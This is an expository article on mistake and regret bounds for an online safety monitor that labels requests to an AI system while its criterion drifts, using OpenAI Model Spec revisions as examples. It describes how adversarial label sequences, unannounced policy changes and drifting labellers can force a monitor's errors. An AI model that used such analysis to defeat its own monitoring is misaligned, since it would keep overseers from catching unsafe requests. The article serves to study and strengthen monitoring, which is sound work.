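# Tracking a shifting safety criterion: concept drift and shifting-expert bounds

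## Online prediction with a fixed rule: mistakes, experts and regret

Online learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a prediction, receives the right answer and adjusts itself before the next case. Its central results are upper limits on the number of errors such a program can make. A safety monitor, a program that labels each request to an AI system as safe or unsafe, learns online if someone checks its labels afterwards and feeds the corrections back. The monitor's *criterion*, or rule, is the function that assigns the correct label to each request at a given time. The criterion may change while the monitor is still learning it, because developers revise usage policies and prohibit new kinds of requests as new threats appear. Most of the mathematical tools for handling a changing criterion come from an older theory in which the criterion never changes.

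### The protocol

Prediction takes place in *rounds*, numbered 1 to $T$. In round $t$, the monitor receives a request, predicts its label, receives the correct label $y_t$, and updates itself. Littlestone (1988) studied this setting in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* and stressed that it has no separate training set, so the learner has to predict from the first example and every error counts. Assuming that a correct label follows every prediction is optimistic, since real monitors often get their labels late or never.

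The monitor consults $N$ *experts* to make its prediction. An expert is a candidate rule or predictor, not necessarily a person. One might flag every request that names a nerve agent, and another might be a trained classifier with a particular threshold. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, allow an expert to be a black box with unknown computing power and private sources of information, because the theory depends only on the expert's predictions.

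A *loss* function scores each prediction against the correct label. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that total loss is the number of mistakes. Two kinds of guarantee follow. A *mistake bound* is an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions over any sequence that meets the stated assumptions. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a stated *comparator*, the rule (or sequence of rules) against which one judges the learner in hindsight. In the classical theory the comparator is the single expert with the lowest total loss over all $T$ rounds, and the usual name for the difference is static regret:

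$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t, y_t) \; - \; \min_{i=1,\dots,N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_{i,t}, y_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the monitor's prediction in round $t$, $f_{i,t}$ is the prediction of expert $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Regret measures the monitor's loss relative to a comparator, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes as the best rule out of a restricted set. The restriction matters a good deal for safety, because a bad monitor can have low regret if every expert in the set is also bad. For example, a monitor that makes 3,000 mistakes while its best expert makes 2,950 has a regret of only 50.

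### One expert is always right: halving

Suppose first that one of the $N$ rules agrees with the criterion on every request, but nobody knows which. Littlestone called a simple strategy for this case the *halving algorithm*. It builds on earlier work by Barzdin and Freivalds, among others. The monitor keeps a list of the rules that have agreed with every label so far. It predicts what the majority of them predict, and after each round it removes the rules that were wrong.

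Whenever the monitor makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list voted for the wrong label, and the monitor removes those rules. So after $m$ mistakes, at most $N/2^m$ rules remain. The perfect rule always remains, so $1 \le N/2^m$, which gives $m \le \log_2 N$.

With $N = 1{,}024$ candidate rules, the first mistake leaves at most 512, the second at most 256, and the tenth leaves only the criterion. The monitor therefore makes at most ten mistakes, however many requests it handles. Doubling the number of candidates adds one mistake to this bound. The amount of computation grows much faster, because the monitor has to evaluate every remaining rule on every request.

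The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone gives the example of a sequence that repeats one input arbitrarily many times before moving on to inputs on which the learner still has everything to learn. A monitor could therefore run for a year without error on routine traffic and then make all ten of its mistakes in one afternoon.

The $\log_2 N$ bound can be loose, because the number of unavoidable mistakes depends on more than the number of rules. Suppose there are 1,024 possible requests and 1,024 rules, each of which flags exactly one request, different for each rule. The majority always votes "safe", and the first mistake reveals the forbidden request, so halving makes at most one mistake. Now suppose the rules are 1,024 possible cut-offs on a risk score. An adversary can keep presenting the score in the middle of the remaining range and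 declare the monitor wrong each time, which forces any deterministic method to make ten ($\log_2 1{,}024$) mistakes.

That quantity is the *Littlestone dimension*, the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that has a request at each branching point, one branch for each label, and a rule in the class that agrees with each path from top to bottom. An adversary can force one mistake per level by walking down the tree and always taking the branch that contradicts the learner. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) states that this depth equals the best mistake bound any deterministic learner can achieve for the class.

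The definition also covers infinite classes, for which $\log_2 N$ gives no finite bound. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2021) gives examples of infinite classes with finite dimension, such as rules defined by polynomial equations of fixed degree. Replacing the equations with inequalities can make the dimension unbounded, as it does for halfspaces, the rules that linear classifiers represent. A class of unbounded dimension has no finite mistake bound, even when some rule in the class is perfect.

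### No expert is perfect: exponential weights

The halving algorithm permanently eliminates any rule that makes a mistake, so one mislabelled request is enough to remove the best rule. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) observed in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that if every rule in the pool is wrong at least once, the algorithm eventually eliminates them all, leaving none to vote.

Their repair is to shrink a rule's influence instead of deleting the rule. Each expert starts with weight 1, the monitor follows the side with the larger total weight, and an expert that errs has its weight multiplied by a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The halving proof carries over almost unchanged. Take $\beta = 1/2$. When the monitor errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and that part shrinks by half, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. Meanwhile an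 expert with $m^*$ mistakes keeps weight $(1/2)^{m^*}$. Comparing the two gives

$$m \le 2.41\,(m^* + \log_2 N).$$

With 1,024 experts, the best of which makes 20 mistakes, the monitor makes at most 72.

Setting $\beta$ closer to 1 brings the multiplier down towards 2 but never below, so this analysis guarantees only that the monitor's long-run error rate is at most about twice that of its best expert. Littlestone and Warmuth removed the factor of two by randomizing the prediction. The monitor computes the weighted average $p_t$ of the experts' predictions, a number between 0 and 1, and flags the request with probability $p_t$. A suitable loss is $|p_t - y_t|$, where $y_t = 1$ for unsafe requests and 0 for safe ones. As *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) explains, this loss is exactly the probability that the random label is wrong, so the total loss is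 the expected number of mistakes.

The standard algorithm of this type is *exponential weights*, also known as Hedge. An expert whose losses so far add up to $L$ has weight $e^{-\eta L}$, where the learning rate $\eta > 0$ sets how sharply the monitor reacts to errors. For any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and is convex in the prediction, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

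The argument again follows the total weight, which starts at $N$. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best expert and $\hat{L}$ that of the monitor. The final total weight is at least the best expert's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so the logarithm of the total weight changes by at least $-\eta L^* - \ln N$. By Hoeffding's lemma, this logarithm changes in each round by at most $-\eta$ times the monitor's loss in that round, plus $\eta^2/8$. Over $T$ rounds, the change is therefore at most $-\eta \hat{L} + \eta^2 T/8$. Combining these two inequalities and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound.

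The first term is the cost of finding the best expert, and it falls as $\eta$ rises. The second is the cost of reacting too strongly to single rounds. They balance at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the result is the static regret bound

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

With $N = 100$ experts and $T = 10{,}000$ requests, the regret bound is $\sqrt{5{,}000 \ln 100} \approx 152$. The learning rate is about 0.061, so one outright error reduces an expert's weight by roughly 6 per cent. If the best expert mislabels 300 of the 10,000 requests, the monitor's expected number of mistakes is at most 452, which is about 1.5 more per hundred requests than the best expert makes. Going from 100 experts to 10,000 only raises the bound from 152 to 215. With 100 experts and a million requests, the bound is about 1,517, ten times as large, but the excess per request is a tenth of what it was.

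No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the best achievable regret approaches $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ as $T$ and $N$ grow, including the constant factor. Their lower bound uses coin flips for both the labels and the experts' predictions. Every learner is then wrong half the time in expectation, while the luckiest of the $N$ experts makes about $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ fewer mistakes.

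The regret bound can be lower when the sequence is easier than the worst case. If the operator knows in advance that the best expert's total loss will be $L^*$, a different choice of $\eta$ reduces the bound to $\sqrt{2L^* \ln N} + \ln N$. For the best expert with 300 mistakes, this is about 57 instead of 152. The operator may not know $L^*$ beforehand, but Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that adjusting $\eta$ to the loss of the currently best expert gives a bound of the same form with roughly twice the leading term.

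The number of rounds is also unknown, since nobody running a monitor knows how many requests it will see. A learning rate that shrinks over the rounds is a simple way to handle this. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that the rate $\sqrt{4 \ln N / t}$ in round $t$ keeps regret below $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ at every $T$, a bound of 215 in the running example.

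For an infinite class of rules, the Littlestone dimension $d$ plays the role of $\ln N$. According to Bun and colleagues, the best possible regret is between order $\sqrt{dT}$ and order $\sqrt{dT \log T}$.

### Any inputs, one comparator

These bounds hold however the requests are generated. Guarantees for ordinary supervised learning typically treat the labelled data as a random sample and hold with high probability over the draw. The proofs above don't use this assumption. They track the size of a list or a total weight, and whatever the request, a mistake removes at least half of the list, or a loss removes at least a certain amount of weight. The bounds therefore still hold if the mix of topics changes overnight or an attacker picks each request after studying the monitor. Randomised prediction adds only the condition that the attacker cannot see the coin flip before the correct label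 is fixed.

When an opponent this strong can choose arbitrary labels, no method can promise to make fewer mistakes than random guessing, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge. Halving can bound the number of mistakes because it assumes that the pool contains a perfect rule. Exponential weights doesn't need that assumption because its guarantee is on regret, the difference between the monitor's loss and the comparator's, and a sequence that no rule can predict well raises both losses.

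All of these results assume a comparator that stays the same from the first round to the last. In Littlestone's setting, a single target function labels the entire sequence, and the regret bounds compare the learner's loss with the total loss of a single expert. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Online Learning with Shifting and Drifting Experts*, point out that such a bound is meaningful only if one expert does well throughout, and that often different experts do well on different parts of the sequence.

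Suppose that rule A is the criterion for the first 5,000 requests and rule B for the remaining 5,000, and that the two disagree on a tenth of the requests in each half. Each rule then makes 500 mistakes over the whole run, whereas following A and then B would produce none. If no other expert among the 100 does better than A and B, exponential weights is still guaranteed to make at most 652 expected mistakes. This bound holds even if most of the mistakes fall just after the change, when B's weight is tiny.

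## What it means for a safety criterion to change, and how change is measured

In the example of rules A and B, the same request could have one correct label in round 4,000 and a different one in round 6,000. This is *concept drift*, a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct labels. *Input shift* is a change in the requests that arrive, while the correct label of each request stays the same.

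The criterion assigns the label $c_t(x)$ to request $x$ in round $t$. It has changed if $c_t(x) \neq c_{t-1}(x)$ for at least one $x$. In practice, one can test for this by asking whether a request with the same wording and context would have had the same correct label last month.

The difference matters because the fixed-rule bounds hold under any input shift, but a single change of rule can void halving's guarantee. While A is the criterion, halving deletes B the first time the two disagree and never restores it, even if B later becomes the criterion.

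### Hard cases

Suppose a policy prohibits help with making explosives, and someone discovers that the monitor misses such requests when they are written as chess commentary. Nobody had sent a request like this before, but the correct label would already have been "unsafe". A newly invented attack is therefore input shift, however many errors it causes.

Whether an event counts as a change of rule or as input shift depends on what one treats as the input. Suppose drug dealers adopt the name of a sweet as a code word. For a monitor that reads only keywords, the correct label for that word flips, which looks like a change of rule even though nobody has edited the policy. A monitor that reads the whole conversation might be able to tell the two uses apart, and the same event would then count as input shift.

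Prohibiting a category of requests clearly changes the rule if people were already sending such requests. For example, a company might allow users to clone a public figure's voice and later ban it. The case is less clear when a product and its rules arrive together. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists new capabilities and products among the usual reasons for revising the Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its examples include rules for autonomous agents. If nobody could send a certain kind of request before the product existed, the new rules contradict no earlier label. A single rule can then agree with all the labels from before and after the launch, and the learner only has to deal with new inputs.

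OpenAI also revises the document when different reasonable readings of a passage lead to different behaviour. Whether such a clarification changes the rule depends on how people read the passage before. Suppose 1,000 requests fell under an ambiguous clause, labellers marked 700 of them safe and 300 unsafe, and the developer then clarified that all of them are unsafe. If the strict reading is taken to have been the rule all along, a comparator that follows it throughout never switches but makes 700 mistakes on the old requests. If the rule is taken to have changed, a comparator that follows the lenient reading first and the strict one afterwards makes only 300 mistakes but switches once. The theory allows either description of the same labels.

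Labellers can also start to apply an unchanged policy differently, perhaps because a new team is more lenient than the old one. If the written policy is the criterion, the new labels are wrong more often. But an online learner is not given the policy, and its guarantees count errors against the labels it receives, even when those labels are wrong. A monitor with an excellent guarantee will therefore depart from the policy as its labellers do, while its measured error rate stays low. This is probably the most dangerous case for a safety monitor, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from a legitimate revision of the policy.

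### Revisions of a real policy

The Model Spec mostly governs how a model should respond, so a monitor that enforced it would take a request and a draft reply as input and label whether the reply complies. OpenAI publishes dated revisions, so readers can see how a criterion changes in practice.

The 18 August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists one addition, a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and one removal, of outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before they answer). It also lists two clarifications, one about appropriate relational interactions with teenagers and one about false or unsupported premises. The rest is "a few other small changes and copy edits", which readers cannot classify from the notes alone.

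These categories describe changes to the text, and the effect on labels can be different. The removal may change few labels. In March, OpenAI gave an example of guidance that was no longer needed. The Spec had told earlier models to show their work on problems that need calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. Once such guidance is deleted, a reply that doesn't show its work no longer breaks the rules, but newer models give few such replies. The clarification about teenagers could change more labels than the removal if labellers had been accepting replies that it rules out.

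The next revision, on 29 October, changed far more of the text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising the document around five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The new name changes sentences throughout the document but does not by itself change any label.

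In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a comparison of the two versions and found that the red-line principles were unchanged and that the document as a whole was similar in practice to its predecessor. He noted one small edit, which moved the control of side effects from "root" level, where users cannot override a rule, to "user" level, where they can do so explicitly. In principle, this edit changes the correct label whenever a user tells the model not to worry about side effects. It may make no practical difference if users already had that freedom, as an AI model cited by Mowshowitz concluded.

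OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024 and a greatly expanded, 63-page version in February 2025, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* covered at the time. The release notes record further updates on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025, and another in August 2026. With the October 2026 revision, that makes five updates in 412 days, at intervals of 45, 52, 243 and 72 days, an average of 103.

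The true number may be higher, since the release notes have no entry for the February 2025 version. This is also only one company's timetable, so it is weak evidence of how often similar documents change, such as the constitution that Anthropic uses to guide its models. A monitor that judged 10,000 replies a day over those 412 days would go through more than four million rounds, and its criterion would be revised four times after the starting version.

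### Abrupt or gradual, announced or unannounced

A published revision is an abrupt, announced change, in which new text replaces the old on a set date. The labels need not change on that date. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to the Spec, and says it usually writes the document for behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Human labellers can lag too. If a tenth of the team moves to the new guidelines each day, the share of labels that follow the new rule rises from zero to one over ten days. The monitor's labels therefore change gradually even though the developer changed the text only once, and during those ten days different people can give the same request different labels.

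An announcement tells the operator when the criterion changes and at least part of what changes, so the operator can restart the monitor or relabel old examples under the new text before the first new request arrives. Without an announcement, the monitor can detect the change only through labels that contradict its predictions, so it must make some mistakes first.

Many real changes are only partly announced. The August entry announces an update but does not specify its smaller edits, and an operator who relied on the release notes alone would have missed the February 2025 version. Shifts in labelling habits are usually not announced. The standard tracking algorithms assume this harder case, in which the learner receives labels but no other signal that the rule has changed. Their guarantees therefore also cover announced changes, although the algorithms do not use the announcement.

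### Four measures of change

The number of *switches*, $k$, is the number of rounds at which the comparator changes. They divide the rounds into $k+1$ segments, each with a fixed comparator. Because we choose the comparator in hindsight, $k$ can be smaller than the number of revisions to the criterion. If a revision affects only three of a million requests, a comparator that doesn't change at that revision makes three more mistakes but has one fewer switch.

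For a policy made up of separate clauses, $Z$ is the total number of clause edits over all rounds, where an edit adds, removes or rewrites a clause. The August update counts as one switch, but it adds at least four to $Z$ if each item in the release notes corresponds to at least one clause edit. A bound that depends on $Z$ can be tighter because most of a policy survives each revision, whereas $k$ counts a one-clause edit the same as a complete rewrite.

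The *drift rate* $\Delta$ measures the effect on labels instead of the amount of editing. It is the largest probability that two successive rules disagree on a random request:

$$\Delta = \max_{2 \le t \le T} \; \Pr_x\left[c_t(x) \neq c_{t-1}(x)\right].$$

Renaming the model throughout the document leaves $\Delta$ at zero. The measure depends on the traffic as well as the rule. Banning a previously permitted subject gives $\Delta = 0.0001$ if one request in 10,000 touches on it, and $\Delta = 0.01$ if one in 100 does. $\Delta$ also requires that requests come from a probability distribution, which the fixed-rule bounds did not assume.

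Some comparators are points in a space, such as a numerical threshold or the list of weights in a linear classifier. For these one can add up the distances between successive comparators $u_1, \dots, u_T$, which gives the *path length*. Aggarwal (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, defines it as

$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert.$$

The measures can give very different results even in a simple case. Suppose every request has a risk score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and the policy's only clause makes a request unsafe if its score is at or above a threshold. A jump in the threshold from 0 to 1 reverses the policy completely, from flagging every request to flagging practically none. The table compares four ways the threshold could move over 1,001 rounds, with the comparator following it exactly.

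| Movement of the threshold | $k$ | $Z$ | $\Delta$ | $P_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeps from 0.50 to 0.60 in 1,000 equal steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Creeps from 0 to 1 in 1,000 equal steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Jumps once from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternates between 0 and 1 in every round | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The creep from 0.50 to 0.60 has a thousand times as many switches as the complete reversal, but its path is one tenth as long. Aggarwal uses a sequence like the one in the second row to show that a comparator can change in every round and still have a path no longer than that of a single jump across the whole range.

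In this example, the distance between two thresholds equals the share of requests whose labels differ between them only because all scores are equally likely. If 80 per cent of requests had scores between 0.50 and 0.60, a single move from 0.50 to 0.60 would still have a path length of 0.1 but change 80 per cent of the labels.

The measures $k$ and $Z$ suit a document that is revised occasionally. When a standard shifts a little every day, $k$ can be almost as large as $T$, so $\Delta$ or $P_T$ is more informative. A comparator with few switches can also describe a gradual change if it only has to approximate the true rule. In the first row of the table, a threshold fixed at 0.55 for the whole run disagrees with the true rule on about 2.5 per cent of requests, or about 25 in total. Switching once, from 0.525 to 0.575 halfway through, reduces the total to about 13.

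### Why change needs a limit

If there is no limit on how often the rule can change, an adversary with a copy of a deterministic monitor can make the monitor wrong in every round. The adversary runs the copy to see which label the monitor will predict, then chooses the rule that contradicts it, either "every request is safe" or "every request is unsafe". After 10,000 rounds, the monitor has made 10,000 mistakes, while the adversary's sequence of rules has made none. Choosing labels by coin flip would have led to about 5,000 mistakes.

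Randomising the predictions does not solve the problem. An adversary who knows the probability $p_t$ that the monitor will flag a request, but not the outcome of the coin flip, can choose the label the monitor is less likely to predict. The monitor then makes a mistake with probability at least one half in every round, and its expected regret against the sequence of rules is at least $T/2$.

A fixed rule gives the adversary much less freedom, because at least one rule has to agree with all the labels so far. If the rule can change freely, earlier labels don't constrain the next one, so the monitor can't learn anything from them.

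The argument rules out a useful worst-case guarantee that makes no assumption about how much the criterion changes. It doesn't predict how a real monitor will perform, because policy teams don't revise their rules to make a monitor fail.

A short path does not by itself limit the number of mistakes. Suppose the adversary sends a request with a score of exactly 0.50 in every round. If the monitor is about to predict "unsafe", the adversary sets the threshold to 0.5001, which makes the request safe. Otherwise the adversary sets it to 0.50, which makes the request unsafe. The monitor is wrong in all 10,000 rounds, yet the path length stays below 1, less than that of one complete reversal.

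A limit on $k$ stops this adversary because it soon runs out of switches. A limit on $\Delta$ works if the requests are random, since only about one request in 10,000 then falls between 0.50 and 0.5001. Path length becomes useful when the loss for a near miss is small. Aggarwal, for instance, assumes convex losses whose slope is at most some number $G$, so moving the comparator by a distance $d$ changes its loss by at most $Gd$. Even then, if the comparator moves far enough in total, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

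## Mistake bounds when the rule is replaced or edited

Restarting the monitor's learning from scratch after each change is crude, but it gives a useful guarantee if the rule changes only $k$ times. Suppose for now that every label is correct and that the criterion is always one of $N$ known rules. If the developer announces each change, the monitor can put all $N$ rules back on halving's list each time. Halving then makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes in each of the $k+1$ segments, or $(k+1)\log_2 N$ in total. With 1,024 rules and five changes, the bound is 60 mistakes.

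The announcement only needs to give the date of the change. If it also gave the new rule in a form the monitor could run, the monitor would have nothing left to learn.

### Restarting without an announcement

When changes are unannounced, the monitor can restart whenever its list of rules is empty. An empty list means no single rule agrees with all the labels since the last restart, so the criterion must have changed.

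To bound the mistakes, call the rounds between one restart and the next a phase. As long as at least one rule remains, the halving argument limits the monitor to $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor$ mistakes in that phase. In the round that empties the list, every remaining rule predicts the wrong label, and therefore so does the monitor. A completed phase thus contains at most $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$ mistakes. It also contains at least one change of rule, and no change belongs to two phases, so there are at most $k$ completed phases. The unfinished phase at the end adds at most $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor$ mistakes, which gives

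$$m \le (k+1)\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + k.$$

For 1,024 rules and five changes, the bound is 65 mistakes. Not knowing when the rule changes adds only one mistake per change to the bound.

No deterministic method can do much better on every set of rules. If the rules are 1,024 cut-offs on a risk score, then after each change an adversary can restart its strategy of always presenting the middle score. This forces ten mistakes in each of the six segments, or 60 in total, even if the adversary announces every change.

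If the old and new rules disagree only on rare requests, the list may stay non-empty for months after the change, which delays the restart. The delay does not weaken the bound, because the monitor makes no mistakes while its predictions match the labels. But it makes the restart date a poor estimate of when the policy changed.

Some sets of rules have a Littlestone dimension below $\log_2 N$, and each change can then add fewer mistakes to the bound. In *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, Daga and Ramu (2026) calculated this dimension exactly for rules that flag scores within a certain band. With 45 possible scores there are 1,036 such rules, counting the one that flags nothing. The halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on this set, while the best learner makes at most nine. If the rule changes five times unannounced, restarting the best learner instead of the halving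 algorithm gives a bound of 59 mistakes.

### Wrong labels and a floor under the weights

A single wrong label breaks the proof, because an empty list no longer shows that the rule has changed. Suppose rule A is the criterion throughout, and halving deletes it because of one mislabelled request. Later correct labels may then delete every other rule, and the monitor restarts even though the criterion hasn't changed. It may make ten more mistakes before it finds A again.

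Counting wrong labels along with changes repairs the argument, but the resulting bound is weak. Each completed phase contains a change or a wrong label, so with $w$ wrong labels there are at most $k+w$ completed phases. With 1,024 rules, each wrong label can therefore add 11 mistakes to the bound, as many as a complete replacement of the policy.

The weighted majority algorithm handles wrong labels better because it never deletes a rule, but on its own it reacts too slowly to a change. In the earlier example, B replaces A halfway through, and each rule makes 500 errors while the other is the criterion. If every error halves a rule's weight, B has weight $2^{-500}$ at the halfway point, while A still has weight 1. A then outweighs B until it makes its 500th and last error in the second half.

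Littlestone and Warmuth solve this problem by limiting how small a weight can get. In their variant, an expert that errs has its weight multiplied by $\beta$ only if the weight is more than $\gamma/N$ of the total. No weight can then fall below $\beta\gamma/N$ of the total. With $N = 1{,}024$, $\beta = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1/32$, the minimum share is $1/65{,}536$, or $2^{-16}$. After the change, B's weight catches up with A's once A has made only about 16 errors.

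The drawback is that discredited rules keep some influence. Together, the rules whose weights are too small to reduce hold at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the total. When the monitor errs, the total weight therefore shrinks at least by the factor

$$u = \frac{1+\beta}{2} + (1-\beta)\gamma,$$

which is below 1 as long as $\gamma < 1/2$. Now consider a segment in which the best expert makes $m_i$ mistakes. That expert starts the segment with at least $\beta\gamma/N$ of the total weight, and its own weight shrinks by $\beta$ at most $m_i$ times. The total can't fall below this one weight, so the number of mistakes the monitor makes in the segment is at most

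$$\frac{\log_2 \frac{N}{\beta\gamma} + m_i \log_2 \frac{1}{\beta}}{\log_2 \frac{1}{u}}.$$

The argument works for any division of the rounds into segments, so the monitor doesn't need their starting points as input. With the values above, the bound is about $2.6\,(16 + m_i)$ per segment. The table compares this bound with restarted halving for 1,024 rules and five unannounced changes, assuming the current rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong.

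| Wrong labels | Restarted halving | Weights with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 249 |
| 10 | 175 | 275 |
| 100 | 1,165 | 508 |
| 1,000 | 11,065 | 2,844 |

Restarting has the better guarantee if there are at most 21 wrong labels. For a monitor that handles 10,000 requests, that is an error rate of at most about 0.2 per cent, which is hard for human labellers to achieve. At 1,000 wrong labels, restarted halving's bound exceeds the number of requests, so it gives no useful guarantee. These figures compare guarantees, and either method may make fewer mistakes on a particular sequence.

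Both bounds depend on $k$, so adding one item to a long policy costs as much as replacing the policy.

### Editing a list of prohibited features

To get a lower mistake bound for small edits, we need rules made of parts. Suppose a policy is a list of prohibited features, such as "names a nerve agent" or "asks for a private address", drawn from $n$ candidates. A request is unsafe if it has at least one feature on the list, so the rule is a disjunction.

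In *Tracking the Best Disjunction*, Auer and Warmuth (1998) study how to make predictions while the list changes. They measure change by the number of edits, $Z$, where each edit adds or removes one feature. If the learner starts with no list, the features on the first list also count as additions.

The number of *attribute errors*, $A$, measures noise. For a single request, it is the smallest number of features that must be added to or deleted from the request to make the current list agree with the label. A request with no listed features that a labeller marks as unsafe has one attribute error, since adding one listed feature would justify the label. A request with three listed features that a labeller marks as safe has three, since all three would have to be deleted.

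Their algorithm, SWIN, adapts Littlestone's Winnow, which keeps one weight for each feature and changes the weights by multiplication. SWIN adds a floor, much like the one under the experts' weights. It has two parameters, a factor $\alpha > 1$ and a small number $\beta$ that sets the floor, and each weight $w_i$ can start at $\beta/n$. In each round, the randomised version works as follows:

1. Add up the weights of the features present in the request, and call the sum $r$.
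2. Flag the request with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 as $r$ grows.
3. If the correct label is "unsafe", multiply the weights of the features present by $\alpha$.
4. If the correct label is "safe", divide those weights by $\alpha$, but leave none below $\beta/n$.

The weights don't change if the monitor's prediction was both certain and correct. Features absent from the request always keep their weights.

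### Why an edit costs a logarithm

The proof follows a *potential*, a number that measures how far the weights are from the current list:

$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + \sum_{i \text{ on the list}} \left( \ln \frac{1}{w_i} - 1 \right).$$

The potential is lowest when listed features have weight 1 and the others have as little weight as possible. It can't be negative, because $w - 1 - \ln w \ge 0$ for every positive $w$.

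Suppose the label is "unsafe" and there is no attribute error. Multiplying the weights increases their sum by $(\alpha - 1)r$. At least one listed feature is present, and increasing its weight reduces the second sum by $\ln \alpha$. The potential therefore changes by at most $(\alpha-1)r - \ln\alpha$. It falls a lot when $r$ was small, which is when the monitor was likely to miss the request.

If the label is "safe" and there is no attribute error, no listed feature is present. Dividing the weights then lowers the potential by at least $(1 - 1/\alpha)(r - \beta)$, where $\beta$ accounts for weights that have reached the floor. This drop is large when $r$ is large, which is again when the monitor was likely to be wrong.

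With a suitable flagging probability (one that increases linearly is enough), the potential falls in each round by at least about $(\ln\alpha)/\alpha$ times the probability of a mistake. Only attribute errors and edits can offset this decrease. Each attribute error adds at most $\ln \alpha$ to the potential. Adding a feature to the list raises it by $\ln(1/w_i) - 1$, which the floor limits to at most $\ln(n/\beta) - 1$. Without a floor, the weight of a feature that had appeared in thousands of safe requests could be so small that the monitor would make thousands of mistakes before adapting to the feature's prohibition.

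Removing a feature costs only about 1, since no weight grows much beyond 1. Writing $Z_+$ for the number of additions, including the first list, and ignoring small terms, we get

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \lesssim \alpha \left( A + \frac{Z_+ \ln(n/\beta)}{\ln \alpha} \right).$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the monitor learn new items faster but also makes it overreact to wrong labels. Balancing the two gives about $A + 2\sqrt{A Z_+ \ln(n/\beta)}$. If the count of edits starts and ends with an empty list, half of the edits are additions, so $Z_+ = Z/2$. Choosing $\beta$ to suit $A$ and $Z$ then gives the bound of Auer and Warmuth for the randomised algorithm, up to lower-order terms:

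$$A + \sqrt{2AZ \ln \frac{An}{Z}}.$$

The bound is meant for cases where $A$ is much larger than $Z$, and the operator has to estimate both in advance to set $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Auer and Warmuth also prove lower bounds, which in some cases show that the constant in front of $A$ is right and the constant in the second term is nearly right.

### Five edits to a list of twenty

With $n = 1{,}000$ candidate features, there are $\binom{1000}{20} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{41}$ possible lists of 20, and $\log_2 \binom{1000}{20} \approx 138$. If the developer adds five features and the monitor relearns the list from scratch by halving, it may make about 138 mistakes. Each edit involves only one of the 1,000 features, so learning just the five edits should take on the order of $5\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 50$ mistakes, ignoring constants.

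An adversary can force almost that many mistakes. After the developer adds one feature, there are 980 candidates for it. The adversary sends a request that contains half of the candidates and no feature from the old list, then declares the monitor's prediction wrong. Half of the candidates remain, whichever label the monitor predicted. The adversary can repeat this nine times per addition, so over five additions it can force any deterministic monitor to make at least 45 mistakes.

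A monitor makes far fewer mistakes when the developer removes an item from the list than when the developer adds one. Suppose the monitor knows the old list and that the developer has removed exactly one item. A request that contains any item still on the list remains unsafe, so the first old violation labeled "safe" must contain the removed item and no other item on the old list. The monitor can therefore identify the removed item after one mistake. A monitor of this kind learns new permissions faster than new prohibitions, although the reverse would be safer.

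SWIN's constants are larger than these figures suggest. With correct labels, $\alpha = e$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the potential argument gives a bound of about 26.5 expected mistakes per addition, which is about 132 for the five new items and about 530 for learning all 20 from scratch. Halving's bound for relearning the entire list is only slightly higher than 132, at 138, but halving would have to evaluate $10^{41}$ lists, whereas SWIN stores 1,000 numbers.

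Noise increases the number of mistakes the bound allows for each edit. Suppose a million requests contain 10,000 attribute errors. If we count changes from an empty list at the start to an empty list at the end, the original policy has $Z = 40$, and adding five items raises this to 50. The second term of the bound then rises from about 3,150 to 3,490, or roughly 68 mistakes per added item. The monitor needs $\alpha$ close to 1 to avoid overreacting to wrong labels, but it then adapts more slowly to a real edit.

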